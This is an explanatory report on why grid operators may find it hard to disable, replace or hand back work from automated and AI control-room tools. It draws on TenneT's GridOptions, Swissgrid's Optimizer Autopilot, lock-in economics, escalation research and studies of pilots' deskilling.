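# Lock-in of automated grid management: why an AI system that operators depend on is hard to remove

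## What does automated grid management do, and where does AI come into it?

Automated grid management is the use of software to keep an electricity network in balance and its equipment within safe limits. The organisation responsible for this is called the grid operator. Its control-room operators watch the network around the clock and step in when something drifts out of range. They have relied on software for decades. Most of it is conventional automation, which follows fixed rules or equations, but a growing share is AI, which learns from data.

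Lock-in is a state in which an organisation keeps a system it would not choose again, because removing it would be harder than keeping it. For a grid operator, the worry is that an AI system proves faulty and the control room can no longer manage without it. No grid operator is known to have tried and failed to withdraw an embedded AI system. This report therefore draws on older grid automation, other professions that came to depend on machines, and one large AI removal outside the power sector. Evidence about what control rooms use today is more direct, although much of it comes from grid operators and vendors describing their own tools.

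### Balance and limits

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The grid's frequency, which should be 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, shows how closely the two match. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. When there is a surplus, it rises. Swissgrid (2026), which runs the Swiss high-voltage grid, corrects these imbalances with control energy, which is extra or reduced output that it buys on a balancing market. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, attributes the imbalances to poor weather or consumption forecasts, short-term changes at power plants and unusual flows across borders.

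Lines can overload even on a balanced grid, because power spreads over all available paths according to their impedance, the resistance they offer to alternating current, rather than following a chosen route. Some lines may reach their limits while others have spare capacity, which engineers call congestion. An overloaded line can trip, shift its load onto neighbouring lines and start a cascade of failures.

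Grid operators guard against that with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. Take two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 60 MW, neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120 MW, so the pair already breaks the rule. The secure limit is 50 MW each. This is why planners typically treat only half of the physical capacity as usable, according to Koster (2025). Koster's Delft thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, is based on two half-shifts of observation in a control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. Koster adds that operators sometimes let the N-1 figure reach 120% for a while, knowing that the wrong failure at that moment would cause an overload.

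Operators have a few ways to reduce the load on an overloaded line. Switching equipment in substations changes the paths power can take and costs almost nothing. Redispatch, which means paying producers in one place to generate less and, where necessary, others to generate more, costs money and takes time to arrange. In difficult situations, operators can separate a section of the network from the rest, which relieves the overloaded line but removes some of the backup.

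### One turn of the control-room cycle

The cycle starts with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects voltages, power flows and switch positions from substations every few seconds and carries commands back to remote equipment. The readings go to the energy management system (EMS), the control room's main software.

Raw readings contain errors, and some fail to arrive. The EMS therefore runs a state estimation, a search for the set of voltages across the whole network that fits all the readings best. In its usual form the estimator picks the state *x* that minimises

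Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter ought to show if the grid were in state *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Good meters thus count for more than poor ones, and a reading that clashes with all the others stands out.

Once the EMS has a clean estimate of the grid's current state, it can check whether the grid meets the N-1 rule. It deletes one line, transformer or generator from its model, recalculates the flows, notes any overload, puts the element back and moves on to the next. This produces a list of failures that the grid could not currently withstand. In most control rooms, people still decide what to do about them.

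Koster watched a senior operator handle an overload. The loading of one branch of the network rose to 110%. The operator waited, looked for nearby equipment that might help and checked the forecast, which showed no congestion there. At 120%, the alarms confirmed that he needed to act. He worked out two ways of rerouting the power and ran a study of each in the system, but neither gave enough relief. Redispatch would take too long and a forced shutdown looked too risky. He then ran a study of isolating a section of the grid, which confirmed that this would end the overload but sacrifice N-1 security. He accepted that, specified the switching sequence and passed it to a regional colleague to carry out.

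That gave the operator time for redispatch. A request to one producer covered only part of the 50 MW surplus, and a request to a second covered the rest. While waiting, the operator compared forecasts with live measurements and found the cause, a facility that was producing 70 MW despite a declared output of 0 MW.

The operator came up with every idea in this episode, while the software displayed values, ran calculations and processed the redispatch requests. But he could not have judged any of his three switching options without the studies, or known about the overload without SCADA. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), from the French transmission operator RTE, describes a similar way of working five years earlier, in which staff explored solutions mostly by hand, drawing on experience, and validated them in a simulator. So control rooms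 depended heavily on conventional automation before AI arrived, even where people made all the decisions.

### From forecast to unattended action

A system's importance to a control room depends largely on how much it leaves to people. Marot and colleagues borrow a scale from public transport that runs from manual operation without automatic protection to trains with no staff on board. Four levels are enough for grid work: forecast, advice, approved action and unattended action.

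At the forecast level, software predicts demand, generation or line loading, and people decide how to respond. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has moved in this direction with Google, according to a 2026 headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The forecasts Koster saw at TenneT came out every one to three hours, so they soon went out of date, and they didn't show why the predicted problems would occur.

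Advisory software goes a step further and proposes what to do. At the next level, the software prepares the action and waits for a person to approve it. Programs that locate a fault on a local distribution network, isolate it and restore supply by another route can run this way. Utilities can also let the same programs act without approval, so the difference between approved and unattended action may be only a setting.

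Unattended action is old in this industry. Each control area in Continental Europe has a load-frequency controller that activates balancing reserves automatically, as MathWorks' *Energy Speaker Series* describes. The controller tracks a single number, the area control error, which in simplified form is

ΔP + K·Δf

Here ΔP is the gap between actual and scheduled exchange with neighbouring areas, Δf is the deviation from 50 hertz, and K converts hertz into megawatts. The controller, a deeply embedded form of conventional automation, keeps adjusting generation to push the sum towards zero. It works too fast for anyone to approve individual adjustments.

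AI has also reached the highest level of automation in at least one place. Swissgrid's operators used to estimate the size of each upcoming imbalance and choose the market in which to buy control energy to cover it. In 2025 the company gave this work to its own tool, the Optimizer Autopilot, which determines what control energy the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without operator approval. Operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

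Steiner describes how the Optimizer became automatic, but is a communication manager at Swissgrid and gives no figures for errors or savings. The Optimizer began as a decision-support tool that grew out of several master's theses. Control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because consulting it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. The teams involved then decided to connect the tool's recommendations directly to operations, and they put the automatic version into service between January and May 2025. Busy staff no longer had to consult the tool, but this also removed their most obvious opportunity to disagree with it.

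Other engineers recommend automating more gradually. In POWER Magazine's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*, Ahmed Wafi of the equipment maker Schneider Electric describes a sequence for power plants in which AI first gives recommendations that staff review, and then takes over one control loop at a time. Marot and colleagues would stop well short of full automation, with an assistant that leaves operators in charge. They argue that coordination and accountability still need people, and that staff who only supervise may lose their expertise.

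### GridOptions: advice with the workings shown

The best-documented tool on the advice rung is TenneT's GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Jan Viebahn, a co-author who works at TenneT and led the papers on the tool, elsewhere uses the more careful phrase "one of the first".

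GridOptions deals with congestion through substation switching. The lines at a substation connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits one electrical junction into two, which redirects power through the surrounding network. Operators already use some familiar switching moves, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of substations, and most go unexplored. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes transmission operators' use of the technique as minimal.

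The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flows. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, set out how it plans a day ahead:

1. It calculates the line loadings for every permitted layout and every time step of the next day, with the grid intact and with single elements lost. A simplified, linear form of the power-flow equations makes this fast enough. Layouts in which one failure would cut off part of the network drop out.
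2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It treats the day as a route. Each stop is a layout at a given time, and each move to the next stop has a cost, a weighted sum of five quantities: loading with the grid intact, loading after a single failure, the number of moments at which someone has to switch, the number of open couplers, and the size of each change. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest route.
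4. There is no agreed price for a percentage point of line loading in terms of extra switching, so the tool draws many random sets of weights and solves the problem again for each.
5. It groups similar results and keeps about 20 to 30 strategies. TenneT's ordinary simulation software recalculates these with the full equations before an operator sees them.

Nothing in that list learns from data. Viebahn and Kop's team listed machine learning as a possible improvement, mainly to speed up the calculations. On a strict definition of AI, then, the first version of this tool is conventional automation. It is still relevant here because the tool's relation to the operator is the same whichever method produces its advice.

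A control-room operator sees the strategies side by side in a table. For each hour, it shows the worst loading, with and without a failure, and how much switching the strategy requires. It marks hours that exceed a warning threshold in yellow or red. The table also includes the default strategy, with all couplers closed, which operators prefer whenever it works. From the table, they can open the detailed loadings and then a drawing of the substation with the exact switches to change.

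GridOptions is deliberately laid out to show evidence for and against a range of options and leave the choice to the user, because people under pressure may too readily accept or reject a single recommendation. It works in what *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) calls "assistance mode", in which people make all the decisions and carry out all the actions.

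TenneT found that relatively simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. Computing new strategies every day took too long, and it risked overwhelming the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar layout thoroughly before applying it. TenneT therefore first deployed a fixed shortlist, which it planned to revise perhaps once a month after going through new strategies with the operators. This gives up some of the benefit of the optimisation but keeps the advice within what the operators understand.

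The 2025 evaluation covered all eight senior operators who used the tool. They completed all 11 tasks in the control room, four without difficulty and seven with at least one question. Their trust score was a moderate 69 out of 100. Three operators, two chosen because they had done well in the first round, also rated usability (92) and workload (effectively zero). They sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to operate, a small sign that they still had the underlying knowledge.

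Viebahn and Ayedh's team acknowledge that the study did not include a case in which the tool offered a poor solution. Whether the for-and-against design protects operators from bad advice is therefore untested, though that protection would matter most if the tool went wrong. GridOptions also played no part in the overload that Koster followed. A day-ahead planner is of little help when a plant departs from its declared schedule, and Koster lists the tool as at an early stage of development.

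### How far AI had spread by late 2026

Surveys can overstate how widely the power sector uses AI. In April 2026, the consultancy Deloitte questioned executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. All 60 were piloting or deploying "traditional" AI, 68% generative AI, and 38% agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*. These figures don't distinguish small trials from systems that thousands of people use. The most mature applications were equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, rather than the minute-by-minute running of a transmission grid. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, cited in POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid*, 96% called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages.

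Reporting from October 2026 fits this reading. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, an article for the trade publication Utility Dive, Wilden (2026) found utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. Uneven results and results that nobody could audit held back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". That is a reason for caution about adoption, but it can also make removal harder, because a utility that cannot trace what a system did will struggle to establish that the system is at fault. According to another Utility Dive headline, New York's audit of AI at its utilities cites a risk in "growing dependency".

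There is less sign of AI in transmission control rooms. NESO, the operator of Britain's electricity system, compared the available tools for optimising network layout and found only a handful of transmission operators in the early stages of using machine learning. It judged the user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes its own work with Tapestry, a project of Alphabet's innovation lab, on an optimiser for the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The outputs it lists are designs: an architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface.

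According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme to apply AI to science and energy, funds tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, which are the checks a grid operator makes before it connects a new plant or large customer. The real-time tools would bring AI into the control room. Interconnection is a planning task, and the Texas grid operator ERCOT is also working on machine learning for it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026).

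AI agents have also entered grid management through planning. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents software that lets a language model start grid simulations and summarise the results for a transmission operator. It calls this a first step and treats human oversight as a requirement, partly because of the EU's AI Act. A wrong answer in a planning study can do damage, but engineers have days or weeks to catch it.

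Most AI on the grid in late 2026 therefore predicts or advises. Managers seem to prefer this. In T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, Mike Kerrigan of the utility Southern Company attributes successful adoption to tools that help employees do better work than they could alone. Swissgrid is the clear exception, and it intends to automate more of the control-energy process with a family of products based on the Optimizer.

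### Three ways to remove a system

Removing an automated system can mean disabling it, replacing it or returning its work to people. A grid operator may find one of these easy and another nearly impossible. Each also needs a different fallback, meaning the people, procedures or simpler software that take over when the system stops running.

Disabling means switching a system off, whatever happens to its tasks. TenneT could disable GridOptions at little risk. Operators would lose the dashboard and plan the next day with the studies and familiar switching moves they used before. They would miss some good options and perhaps pay for more redispatch. Disabling a load-frequency controller is riskier, because something or someone else has to take over its task immediately.

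Replacing a system means moving its tasks to another one. Alliander, a Dutch distribution operator, has moved 85 of its applications onto Gridscale X, a Siemens software platform, since the two companies announced a partnership in 2024. The figure comes from *Siemens’ Gridscale X redefines system operations and agentic transmission planning* (2026), a Siemens announcement in BDC Magazine that presents the move as a success and gives no cost. The move shows that a network company can change the software underneath many of its tools while the grid keeps running. But Alliander had years to do it and a willing supplier, and it was not trying to escape from a system that had started to fail.

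Reversion hands the tasks back to people. At Swissgrid, operators would again decide when to activate control energy and which offers to take. They did this until 2025, so many who know how are presumably still on staff. But Swissgrid says it automated because growing volatility from wind and solar power was pushing the manual process to its capacity limits, and Steiner writes that the complexity in real time exceeds what people can analyse. If both are right, operators who took the work back would be overloaded again, on a grid with more wind and solar power than when they handed it over.

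## Why does removal get harder the longer a system is in use?

By 2035, many of the people at Swissgrid who used to choose control energy themselves may have retired or changed jobs, and the company may have built other tools and routines around the Optimizer. Returning the work to people would then be harder than it is today. Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have studied how such choices become harder to reverse. Their evidence comes from typewriters, mainframe computers, video recorders, laboratory investment games and one nuclear plant, so any conclusions drawn from it about AI in a control room are predictions.

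### When a faulty tool becomes the cheaper choice

Suppose a grid operator discovers that one of its tools is faulty. Doing the task by hand would cost 100 a year, in any currency. Using the tool costs 130, because staff have to correct errors and buy extra reserves. However long the tool has been in use, it has five years of service left when the fault is discovered. Returning to manual work would save 30 a year, or 150 in total, without discounting future savings.

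Reversion also has a one-off cost, because the grid operator has to hire and train staff, rewrite procedures and reconnect older software. Assume this cost grows by 30 with each year of use.

| Years in use when the fault is found | One-off cost of reversion | Saving over five years | Net gain from reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 150 | 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 150 | 60 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 7 | 210 | 150 | −60 |
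| 10 | 300 | 150 | −150 |

After year five, the organisation is better off keeping the faulty tool, even though the fault is no less serious than in year one and nobody starting afresh would pay 130 for work that people can do for 100. The organisation is locked in even though keeping the tool is not an error of judgement at that point. The table leaves out the cost of building the tool because that money is gone either way.

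The figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that the one-off cost rises with use. If that cost stayed at 30, reverting would be worthwhile in every year.

### Why the cost of leaving rises

Part of the rise comes from changes around the tool. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes how an organisation adapts to an AI system in its core workflows: it redesigns dashboards around the system's outputs, cuts staff, lets procedures for exceptional cases wither and builds further tools that expect machine-generated inputs. The paper expresses this as

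m(t+1) = m(t) + δ·s(t)

where m stands for how closely the surrounding processes fit the system, s for the share of tasks it handles and δ for the speed of adaptation. If the share stays constant, m grows by the same amount every year, like the one-off cost in the table. If the system takes on more tasks each year, m grows faster and faster. The equation is a modelling assumption, so it supports the direction of the change but not the figure of 30.

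Removing an automated system can also cost far more than introducing it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of firms choosing between human teams and automation, includes separate one-off costs for automating and for rebuilding a human team. Automating involves integration and severance pay. Rebuilding a team involves recruitment, training and the loss of what the old team knew about working together. A pilot project tests only the cost of automating, so a cheap and smooth introduction is poor evidence of how hard removal would be.

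According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), organisations can fit their tools, tests, data structures and staff skills to one supplier's AI models, which makes switching technically complex and unattractive even if a rival product is better. A control room whose operators kept their manual skills could still be tied to a supplier in this way.

### Increasing returns: why there may be nothing to switch to

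The best-known theory of lock-in concerns whole markets. A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because experience with it leads to better versions. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when technologies have increasing returns, a market can settle on one that is not the best available, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not get the market to switch.

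In the model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each also gains something from every earlier adoption of the technology they choose. Take an adopter who prefers B. If A is worth *a* to this adopter before anyone else has adopted it, B is worth *b*, and each earlier adoption adds *s*, then the adopter will nevertheless choose A once

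n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

where n_A and n_B count the earlier adoptions. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, describes this threshold as a point of no return. Beyond it, every newcomer chooses A, whatever their own preference.

Suppose some control rooms value product B at 10 and A at 5, others have the opposite preference, and each earlier adoption of a product adds 2 to its value. Once A is three adoptions ahead, its advantage of 6 outweighs the 5-point preference for B, so every control room buys A. Until one product has that lead, the gap moves up and down like a running count of heads minus tails. The products start with equal chances, but a lead of two adoptions gives A a five-in-six chance of taking the whole market, even if it is no better than B.

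Delay also makes the outcome harder to reverse. When A is three adoptions ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring B's next natural customer back to B. Ten adoptions later, the subsidy would have to exceed 21.

For control rooms, the model predicts that an early leader will gain the operating experience and trained staff, while its rivals never mature. If the leader proves faulty, grid operators will have no good replacement. NESO found that only a handful of transmission operators had begun using machine learning to optimise network layout, which suggests that this market, at least, was not yet locked in.

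Adopters in the model choose once and never leave, so it can explain why a replacement is missing but not what operators would lose by switching the system off. Lock-in is certain only if the supply of adopters is unlimited, whereas there are few transmission operators. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of experience level off.

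In that version, Arthur also wrote that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day. By the time those conditions change, users and the machinery around the technology have adapted to it. This observation fits a control room better than the formal model does. Arthur's examples include the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN. A grid tool trained on today's mix of power stations could likewise stay in use after solar parks and batteries change the power flows.

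### Switching costs: how much a captive customer will put up with

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of switching costs. A buyer faces a switching cost when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment, such as buying equipment or learning to use a product. In a simple two-period model, if the service costs the seller 100 to provide in each period and switching would cost the buyer 40, the seller can charge almost 140 in the second period without losing the buyer. Sellers foresee that profit and compete for it, which pushes the first-period price down to 60. The buyer pays 200 over the two periods, the same as without switching costs.

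A control room should therefore expect cheap pilot projects and expensive renewals. A customer who would tolerate a price rise of almost 40 will also tolerate a decline in performance worth almost 40, so a higher switching cost means a tool can become more faulty before its owner drops it. If the switching cost rises with every year of use, the owner will tolerate a larger decline each year.

There is some evidence that buyers of complex equipment behave like this. Farrell and Klemperer cite Greenstein's finding that US government agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to choose their existing supplier again. The tendency remained after Greenstein controlled for other reasons why an agency and its supplier might suit each other. However, Farrell and Klemperer point out that studies measuring switching costs generally ignore how buyers plan for the future, which is central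 to the theory.

In the two-period model, the early discount makes up for the later overcharge. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, considers this too optimistic, because switching costs raise profits and reduce welfare in most theoretical models. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing empirical evidence on profits. A grid operator that builds its own software, as Swissgrid did with the Optimizer, avoids the overcharge but would still have to pay to rebuild a human team.

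### Escalation: holding on when leaving would still pay

An organisation that finds the fault in year three gains 60 by reverting at once. Psychological research suggests that some would hold on anyway.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play managers making an investment decision. They committed the most money when they were personally responsible for an earlier choice that had gone badly. Staw called this escalation of commitment. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, explained how it can reinforce itself. A larger commitment often does offer a chance of recovering the loss, so each setback becomes a reason to spend more.

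Later experiments leave the size of the effect in doubt. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat Staw's result with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested the idea under the standard rules of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and when the news involved a financial loss. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

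The related sunk cost effect has clearer support. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, let people earn a lottery ticket through work and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse ticket, and the ordinary attachment people feel to things they own explained only about a third of this. Those who kept it were a minority, but switching took no effort and no reputation was at stake.

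In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, with an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years, the cost rose to more than $5 billion (Ross and Staw 1993, *Organizational Escalation and Exit*). The company abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State before it began operation. Dependence cannot explain why the company persisted, since nobody relied on Shoreham for electricity. But its persistence was not necessarily irrational at every step, because finishing a nearly complete plant can make sense even when starting it did not. A simulation of project spending in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues 1988) produces the same pattern without any decision errors.

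In a control room, the managers who championed an AI tool would be the most likely to respond to a fault with more training data, another update or another trial period. Such delay is expensive when the cost of leaving is rising. If managers spend a year trying and failing to rescue the tool after the fault found in year three, only four years of savings remain, worth 120, and the one-off cost of removal has risen to 120. The gain of 60 from removing the tool has disappeared, and from then on the managers are right to keep it. An outsider who arrived then would see that keeping the tool was sound, but might never notice that the managers should have removed it a year earlier.

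### The critics: was there anything better to do?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists, are the best-known critics of this literature. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices constrain later ones, which economists call path dependence. They deny that this alone shows anyone made a mistake, and they distinguish three degrees of it:

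- First-degree path dependence does no harm. The choice is costly to undo, but it was as good as any other.
- Second-degree path dependence causes regret. The choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. A better option was known and feasible, and people failed to take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count an error as a market failure only if it was avoidable, and they think such errors are rare. They test the idea on a table of payoffs from Arthur's article. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, so each adopter in turn chooses A, although B would serve everyone better once there were more than 30 users. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if the adopters know the table, they can foresee this and choose B. If nobody knows it, choosing A was not an avoidable error. If only a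 few people know it, they can make money by acquiring B and subsidising its first users.

They also reject a popular example of lock-in, the victory of the VHS video recorder over the supposedly superior Betamax. On their account, the two machines were technically similar, but VHS had a larger cassette that gave buyers the longer recording time they wanted.

Liebowitz and Margolis note that a firm will sensibly keep inferior equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running something better. The grid operator in the numerical example is in that position when it keeps its faulty tool in year seven. Unlike Arthur's adopters, who cannot coordinate with strangers, the operator both chooses the tool and pays for reversion, so it can foresee the cost and plan for it.

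Klemperer argues that early users have too much influence over what later users get. Whether or not the standard QWERTY keyboard is inferior, there was a chance in the 1800s that someone would later design a better one, and it is unclear what could have persuaded the first typists to wait. Similarly, the first few control rooms to buy a grid software product may determine what others use, even those whose grids are quite different. The argument is sound, but it concerns the choice of product across an industry. It doesn't show that any one grid operator was wrong to let a return to its earlier methods become expensive.

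### Why a firm may keep too little fallback

An error was avoidable only if a precaution against it was available and worth its price. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which examines dependence as an obstacle to stopping AI systems, names three candidates: independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures. All three make a system less disruptive to interrupt, but they cost money while the system is working well.

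Suppose the grid operator can keep the one-off cost of reversion at 60 by spending 5 a year on practice shifts and up-to-date procedures. Any fault comes to light in year ten, by which time this upkeep has cost 50. Reverting from a faulty tool saves 150, so after the 60 for reversion the operator gains 90, not counting upkeep. Without upkeep, reversion would cost 300, so the operator would keep the faulty tool. Upkeep therefore gains the operator 90 if there is a fault and nothing otherwise, which justifies spending 50 only if the chance of a fault exceeds 50/90, or about 56%.

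Few organisations would buy a tool they thought would probably fail. A firm that puts the chance of failure at one in three is right, by its own accounts, to let its fallback decay.

Now suppose that the faulty tool also does 60 a year of harm to the public, through power cuts or higher bills, and that the firm doesn't pay for it. Over five years this comes to 300, so the benefit of reversion for society rises from 150 to 450. That exceeds even the one-off cost of 300 for removal without upkeep, so society would want the tool removed either way. Upkeep cuts the cost of removal from 300 to 60, a saving of 240, so the threshold for society is 50/240, or 21%.

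Between 21% and 56%, the firm and the public want different things, because the firm pays for upkeep every year while most of the benefit would go to other people. This can happen even if no one in the firm is careless or attached to the tool.

The 21% threshold assumes that someone would make the firm remove the tool at a cost of 300. If nobody can, the tool stays in service and keeps harming the public. Upkeep then leads the firm to willingly remove a tool it would otherwise keep, which is worth 450 minus 60, or 390, to society. The threshold drops to 50/390, or 13%, so preparation is most valuable where nobody has the power to order a removal.

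### When dependence does no harm

People who worry about lock-in have to answer the objection that dependence on a better tool is a gain. TenneT's operators, for example, rely on simulation software, and few people would call that a trap.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that assigns each task to whichever person or AI system does it at the lowest cost, adjusted for risk. Once the AI system is cheaper, the work never returns to the person as long as human costs and the organisation's constraints stay the same, even if switching costs are negligible. A control room's failure to return to manual work is therefore no evidence of lock-in, because it may have no reason to return. In the model, work can return to people if the AI system becomes riskier, as it does for a grid operator with a faulty tool. Switching costs begin to matter in that case.

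The objection can hold even if the tool develops a fault. Suppose the tool cost 80 a year while it worked and manual operation would have cost 100, so that ten good years saved 200. If the grid operator then keeps the faulty tool for five years, it loses 150 compared with manual operation, but it is still 50 better off than if it had never bought the tool. By that standard, the operator was right to become dependent, even if it had known the fault would come.

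But the grid operator could have bought the tool and maintained the fallback. It would have saved the same 200, spent 50 on upkeep and 60 on reversion, and finished 90 ahead. With the public's losses included, using the tool without a fallback comes out 250 worse than manual operation, while using it with one comes out 90 better. The objection is a good argument against keeping AI out of the control room, but it doesn't justify letting the fallback go.

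Letting the ability to revert lapse is sometimes the right choice. In the example, upkeep costs more than it is worth to anyone if the chance of a fault is below 13%. Upkeep is also a waste if the one-off cost of reversion rises slowly. If that cost rose by 10 a year instead of 30, it would reach only 100 by year ten. Reversion would then still be worth its cost without any preparation, and spending 50 on upkeep would save just 40. The case for upkeep therefore depends heavily on how quickly the ability to revert decays, which in a control room depends largely on how long staff can still do the work themselves.

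## Do operators lose the ability to work without the system?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job while taking away the practice that prepared them for it. Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, but the argument applies wherever people have to take over from a machine. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators, which usually means watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

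Operators step in after something has gone wrong, when the work takes more skill than normal operation did, but they have had less practice than before the automation arrived. Bainbridge concluded that someone who once controlled a plant well may become a beginner again after a long spell of monitoring. Studies of process operators had found that experienced operators bring a plant to a new output level quickly and smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. If the plant then responds strangely, inexperienced operators struggle to tell whether the cause is a fault or their own last correction.

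Monitoring is hard too. Even motivated people can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working, as they did before the North American blackout of 2003. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, operators can't check each decision as the computer makes it. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Swissgrid's operators, for example, regularly check the Optimizer's results but don't approve each activation.

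Bainbridge relied on reasoning, examples and other people's studies, and did not measure how fast skills fade. Later researchers have tried to measure this in cockpits, clinics and simulators. The evidence from grid control rooms is mainly what operators and other experts say about their work.

### Rust, missing training and retirement

Deskilling can happen in three ways. Operators lose skill when a machine does work they used to do. People who join after the machine arrives never learn to do that work by hand. And those who did learn retire or change jobs.

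Bainbridge discussed how both experienced and new operators can lack the skills to work without automation. People recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, so even veterans become slower and less sure. Newcomers have a bigger problem, because they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from lectures without practical exercises. In 1983 there was already some concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

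A control room can lose a skill through retirement even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a grid company automates a task that all 40 of its operators can do by hand. Four of them retire each year, and their replacements learn only the automated method. After five years, half the staff have never done the task by hand, and after ten years this is true of all of them.

These figures are invented, but they suggest why reversion might cost more each year, as it did in the earlier numerical example. Veterans' skills could fade within months, but staff turnover takes years. In the first years, veterans may therefore need only a refresher course, and they can teach the newcomers. Later, the grid operator has to train everyone from the beginning and may have no one left to do it.

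Rust is the easiest of the three to study, because researchers can switch a machine off and watch what experienced people do.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with and without various automatic systems. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along its route. A copilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

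The pilots could still handle the aircraft. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot on, 23% when they steered by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and 15% when they flew without either aid. These differences were not statistically significant. But only two of the 16 pilots said they practised without the aids at least sometimes.

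The pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight management computer. They had to use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do in training but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who can't complete the landing has to break off. Six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no error of this kind in the whole exercise. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

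Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings for instrument faults and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not deal with it properly. When the altimeter in front of them began to lag, all 16 pilots mentioned it, but five never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots came close enough to stalling to trigger the stall warning. Those who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

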